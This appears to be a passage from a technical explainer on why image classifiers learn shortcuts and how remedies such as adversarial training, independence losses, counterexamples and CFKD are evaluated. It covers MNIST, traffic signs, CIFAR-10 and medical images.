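Adversarial training also favours shortcuts, and Tramèr and colleagues built a small mathematical model to explain why. Each input is a list of numbers with a class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The number x1 equals z/2, so its sign defines the class. The number x2 is +1 or −1 and matches z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, where k describes how noisy the data are.

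In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x2 matches the class (1 + 0.01)/2 = 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. People who assemble a dataset remove odd inputs and standardise the rest, which lowers k to 1 + α for some small α. This leaves x1 unchanged, but with α = 0.1, x2 matches the class (1 + 1/1.1)/2 ≈ 95.5% of the time, which makes it a useful shortcut.

Now compare a classifier that outputs the sign of x1 with one that outputs the sign of x2.

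| Classifier | Accuracy on tidied data | Accuracy against the old labels after the worst change of up to 0.99 | If x1 changes sign and x2 stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x1) | 100% | 0% | Follows the new class |
| sign(x2) | 95.5% | 95.5% | Keeps the old class |

No change smaller than 1 can alter the sign of x2, because x2 is always 1 or −1, but a change of slightly more than 0.5 is enough to alter the sign of x1. For example, if an input has x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1, lowering x1 by 0.6 makes it −0.1. The true class is now −1, but sign(x2) is still +1.

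The classifier that uses x1 scores 0% in the table because it behaves correctly. It changes its answer only when the class changes, but adversarial training with a limit of 0.99 counts each of these changes as an error. This training therefore favours x2, even though x2 is less accurate on unedited data.

These accuracies assume perfect labels. Tramèr and colleagues also allow for a small share of wrong labels, which lowers both accuracies. With 1% wrong labels, sign(x1) is 99% accurate and sign(x2) is 94.5% accurate.

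To explain excessive sensitivity, they added d weak features, each of which is random noise with mean z/√d and variance k. With d = 10,000, each mean is only 0.01 or −0.01. Together, the weak features would identify the class about 83% of the time in the tidied data but only 54% of the time in the world. Shifting each feature by 0.02 in the wrong direction reverses its mean, so a classifier that relies on these features is vulnerable to tiny coordinated changes.

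Tramèr and colleagues argue that the most accurate classifier relies on the weak features, but their argument has a gap. The label errors are random, so the weak features add no information about the label beyond what x1 provides, and the most accurate classifier uses x1 alone. If x1 were hard to learn, an alternative they mention in a footnote, the weak features would be useful to a classifier. The gap doesn't affect the result for x2.

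### From the model to MNIST

In MNIST, x2 could be the number of pixels brighter than one half, the cue for 8 mentioned earlier. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this count also withstands changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, because they can't push a blank or fully inked pixel across one half. Edits within this limit can make an 8 look like a 3 to people while leaving the count almost unchanged.

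Training a model to ignore such changes therefore favours the count over strokes that the changes can fade. The count alone can't separate ten digits, so a real network would need to combine many features of this kind. The certified model described earlier suggests that enough of them exist, since it classifies most new test digits correctly while provably ignoring every change of up to 0.4.

The training images don't expose the mistake either. Two digits with different labels conflict only if some image lies within the limit of both, because the model would then have to give that image two labels. At a limit of 0.4, this happens only if no pixel differs between the two digits by more than 0.8. Digits of different classes hardly ever conflict, because at least one pixel is nearly always fully inked in one and blank in the other. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large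 MNIST might not contain edited digits like theirs, because the dataset is so standardised.

The mathematical model only partly explains how networks behave on real digits. In the model, the smallest class-changing edit has the same size for every input, but the human study found that some digits need larger edits than others. Adversarial training is also harmless in the model as long as the limit stays below this size. But real networks followed somewhat fewer edits even after training with limits below 0.1, which should be too small to change the class of most digits, so something outside the model must contribute to the decline.

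Another assumption is that an editor can change x1 without changing x2. This is roughly true of the bright-pixel count when the edits are faint, but not when they use full ink. Erasing two strokes to turn an 8 into a 3 lowers the count, so a classifier that relied on the count might change its answer to 3 for the wrong reason. The model also uses a single number to define the class, but the written digit rules show how hard it is to find even a short list of parts that defines a digit.

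The least tested assumption concerns the tidying. Tramèr and colleagues only presume that the bright-pixel count has little to do with 8s in general. Checking this would require measuring the count on handwriting with many kinds of pens, sizes and page layouts.

### Rotating and shifting the training digits

If an experimenter knows that x2 is irrelevant, randomising it in the training data leaves x1 as the only reliable feature. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST by combining adversarial training with small rotations and shifts. They made ten randomly rotated and shifted versions of each training digit, searched for the most damaging pixel change to each version, and trained the network on the worst of the ten. They repeated this with limits on the pixel change from 0 to 0.4. For limits of 0.25 and above, training converged only if they started at 0.2 and raised the limit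 in small steps.

Networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people on more of the class-changing edits than those trained without them, but the ones trained with large attack limits still did worse than an undefended model. The rotations and shifts also made it harder for networks to resist attacks as the limit grew, as one would expect if the extra resistance had come from ignoring real changes to the digit.

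Retraining on randomly rotated and shifted digits may be a weak remedy because these changes hardly alter the number of bright pixels, so the classifier can still rely on that cue. Varying the thickness of the strokes would target the cue directly. The program that made the test edits also used rotations and shifts, so it is hard to tell how far the improvement extends beyond these edits.

### Making the network use all the evidence

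The independence cross-entropy loss of Jacobsen and colleagues doesn't require the experimenter to know the shortcut, but it does require an invertible network like the one used for metameric sampling. The leftover numbers in such a network contain all the information missing from the ten class scores. Ordinary training on shiftMNIST can encode the border pixel's position in the class scores and the digit's shape in the leftover numbers.

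The new loss adds a second classifier, which tries to read the digit from the leftover numbers. For a single image, the main part of the loss is

L = −ln p + ln q,

where p is the probability that the class scores give to the correct digit and q is the probability that the second classifier gives to it. The second classifier learns to raise L, and the network learns to lower it. If p and q are both 0.99, L is 0. If the network keeps p at 0.99 but removes so much information from the leftover numbers that the second classifier can only guess, q is 0.1 and L falls to about −2.3. Because an invertible network can't discard the shape of the digit, it has to move that information into the class scores.

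Jacobsen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the class scores then keep all the information about the label even when a cue disappears. The leftover numbers must contain no information about the label in training, and the change to the images must not add any. Nor can the change make the digit identifiable only from the class scores and leftover numbers together. The proof concerns only the information in the class scores, so it doesn't guarantee that the highest score belongs to the correct digit.

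| Planted cue in shiftMNIST | Test error with ordinary loss | Test error with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Border pixel, removed for the test | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Background texture, shuffled for the test | 73.71% | 59.99% |

Both rows compare the same invertible network with and without the new loss, which cut its error rate by 22 and 14 percentage points. Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 38 points, but that figure compares the invertible network trained with the new loss to an ordinary ResNet, which did worse than the invertible network even without the new loss.

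An error of about 35% is still very high for MNIST. One likely reason is that the loss never penalises using a shortcut. It makes the network use the digit's shape to compute the class scores, but the network can keep using the border pixel too, so removing that pixel still affects the prediction.

The loss had a clearer effect on metameric sampling. After training with it, images sampled with the class scores held fixed changed in style but remained the same digit.

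### Retraining on rule-breaking images

Dankworth and colleagues started with the networks they had trained on traffic signs with planted rectangles, one colour per class. They retrained each network on equal numbers of clean images and images altered to make that network break a written rule about signs.

They compared this with standard adversarial retraining, which uses changes that make the network predict the wrong class. As a control, they also retrained networks on changes that made them satisfy the rules *more* often. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs on the original images, which had no planted rectangles.

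| Network | Before retraining | Standard attacks | Rule-breaking attacks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

The vision transformer improved from 0.132 to 0.939, but very little of this gain came from breaking rules, since the control reached 0.925 and standard retraining reached 0.926. The lead of 0.013 over standard retraining is probably real, because the scores varied little between runs (standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.008). ResNet-8 has a larger lead, 0.020, but its scores varied so much that chance could easily explain it.

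Standard attacks may work so well here because the planted cue is small and depends on colour. A change of up to 0.3 per pixel can shift the rectangle's colour towards that of another class. If the label stays the same, the network learns that the colour is unreliable. Dankworth and colleagues say it is an open question whether their advantage would persist, or grow, with more realistic shortcuts.

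If the "clean" half of the retraining images had no rectangles, it alone might account for most of the improvement, because a network can't classify those images by the colour of a rectangle. Retraining on clean images only would be a useful additional control.

Retraining on rule-breaking images also left the vision transformer with a lower score under standard attacks, 0.676 compared with 0.885 after standard retraining. None of these scores is a follow rate. Both kinds of retraining teach a network to keep the old label under changes of up to 0.3, and in experiments by Tramèr and colleagues this made digit classifiers excessively invariant. Retraining could therefore remove a planted shortcut but also make a network worse at recognising when a change has produced a new digit.

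### Adding counterexamples to a known cue

When the experimenter knows the shortcut, the most direct remedy is to add images in which the cue appears with the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Stable but Wrong* with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. After 30 passes through the ordinary training images, they continued training with a slightly brightened 4-by-4-pixel patch in the lower right corner of every automobile image.

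The shortcut was measured by adding the marker to 9,000 test images of things other than automobiles. This changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% before the network was trained on any marked images. The network also recognised only 48.3% of automobiles without the marker.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the network with 10, 50 or 200 additional images. Half were automobiles without the marker, and half were images of other classes with the marker and their correct labels. A matched control used the same photographs and labels without the marker. Each update also included 5,000 ordinary training images per pass so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned. The table shows the share of predictions that the marker still changed after retraining.

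| Additional images | Counterexamples with the marker | Same images without the marker | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 24.8% | 24.3% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 25.7% | 25.4% |

The control matters because further training reduced the marker's effect by about nine points even without counterexamples. With 50 images, the main comparison Zhang and colleagues had chosen in advance, the counterexamples reduced it by another 15 points. This extra reduction appeared in all five independently trained networks. Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, but the marker still changed far more predictions than it had before the network learned the shortcut.

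Retraining did little harm to networks that had never learned the shortcut. Their overall accuracy did not fall by more than one percentage point in any run.

This is good evidence that a few dozen well-chosen images can weaken a known shortcut, but weaker evidence that the network now recognises automobiles by their defining features. The retest used new photographs with the same marker in the same corner, so the network may only have learned to ignore that patch. The measure also counts switches to any class, and counting only switches to "automobile" would measure the planted link more directly.

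### Generated counterexamples

In practice, people may not know which cue to put in the counterexamples. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a method that works in rounds and uses the classifier's weaknesses to find counterexamples.

1. An image generator alters each training image until the classifier changes its prediction.
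2. A teacher, who may be a person, judges whether the true class has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the larger set, and the next round begins.

Suppose a digit classifier predicts 8 whenever a corner pixel is bright. The generator would soon brighten that pixel in an image of a 3, changing the classifier's prediction from 3 to 8. A teacher would still label the image 3, so it would become a counterexample to the shortcut, even though nobody had suspected the pixel beforehand.

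In Bender and colleagues' written explanation, the third step also adds images whose class did change, with the new label, but their pseudocode leaves these images out. The difference could matter for edited digits, because images with a new label teach a classifier to change its prediction when the class changes, while images that keep their old label mostly teach it to hold its prediction.

They measured success by average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to the four combinations of class and cue. One of their datasets, with 1,507 images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, shows why. Biologists tell the stages apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but follicles at the later stage are also usually larger, so a classifier that looked only at size could get 82% of the images right. It would get every small follicle at the later stage and every large one at the earlier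 stage wrong, for an average group accuracy of 50%.

| What defines the class | Accidental cue | Before | After CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smile | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancer cells in a tissue slide | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
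| Cell layers of a follicle | Size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

CFKD did best on four of the five datasets. Bender and colleagues say the comparison disadvantaged their method because the other methods received perfect information about which images contained the cue. But CFKD also had privileged information, because in most experiments its teacher was a second network trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation. Such a teacher is useful for research, but anyone who had one could often use it instead of the flawed classifier.

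Human teachers also improved the classifier in a test with the squares. A teacher that answered at random reduced it to guessing, so correct labels were needed for the improvement. In a separate comparison without a teacher, retraining on images altered without targeting the classifier's weaknesses raised the score to only 54.9% for the squares and 63.1% for the smiles. The random teacher can't show how much generated images help on their own, because its answers add wrong labels.

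The result depends heavily on the image generator, which can't produce counterexamples to a cue it can't alter. With the fast diffusion method of Weng and colleagues, which edited the pacemakers in X-rays, CFKD reached 88.1% on the squares but only 50.8% on the tissue slides, lower than before retraining.

### How the remedies compare when data are scarce

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other remedies in a setting meant to resemble medical work, with few images and very strong shortcuts. Two of them use explanations of the network's decisions to find the direction in its internal activations that corresponds to the cue, then suppress it or penalise the network for relying on it. The other two give more weight to rare combinations of class and cue. One focuses training on the group with the largest errors, and the other retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of images.

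Explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD was the most consistent. This isn't independent confirmation, because Delzer and Bender also helped develop CFKD. Their findings about practical obstacles are probably more useful to someone choosing a method.

All the remedies except CFKD require information about which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore tested these methods both with the true information and with the output of SpRAy, a tool that groups images by which pixels influenced the network's decision. SpRAy performed poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images departed from the usual pairing of cue and class.

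The same scarcity makes it hard to choose between retrained models. If 4% of the images in a 200-image validation set break the link, there are only eight exceptions. Each one changes the accuracy on the exceptions by 12.5 percentage points. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut can still score 96% overall, so someone who picks the model with the highest validation accuracy may well pick the one that relies most on the shortcut.

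### Retesting with edits from another source

A retrained classifier needs to be tested on new edits made by a different method from the one used in training. Otherwise it can pass the test by learning to recognise traces of the editing method. For example, the automated search of Tramèr and colleagues copies only pixels that differ from the original by more than one half, so the copied strokes often lack the faint grey edges of ordinary MNIST strokes. A network trained on thousands of these images could learn to rely on hard-edged strokes and ignore the rest. It would then classify new edits from the same program well without learning anything about digits.

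Suppose a network follows 50% of the program's edits and 50% of handmade edits. After retraining on other edits from the program, it follows 90% of the program's edits but only 55% of the handmade ones. Most of the apparent improvement would be specific to the program's edits, and 55% would be the better estimate of how well the network now follows the class rule.

A fair retest for digits could work like this:

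1. Make the training edits from MNIST training digits with the automated search. Include class-preserving partners, so that the network can't learn to change its answer whenever it detects an edit.
2. Make the retest edits by hand from test digits, with editors who haven't seen the program's output. Match the sizes of the class-changing and class-preserving edits as before.
3. Let human raters label both sets without knowing which is which.
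4. Retrain a second copy of the network for the same time on the same original digits without the edits. This copy shows how much of the improvement comes from additional training.
5. Choose the final version of each network before running either on the retest edits, then compare their follow and hold rates.

If the experimenter planted a cue, the retest should also vary that cue. For the automobile marker, the experimenter could move the patch to another corner, change its shape, or attach it to a different class. If the network classified images correctly with the original marker but not with these variants, that would show it had learned a narrow exception.

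By this standard, the tests of CFKD are among the fairer, because they used ordinary images instead of the generator's output. The rotation experiment is weaker because it applied the same operations to its training and test images.

Each set of retest edits can be used only once. If the experimenter adjusts the training after a poor result and tests again on the same edits, those edits begin to influence which model is chosen, even if the network never trains on them.
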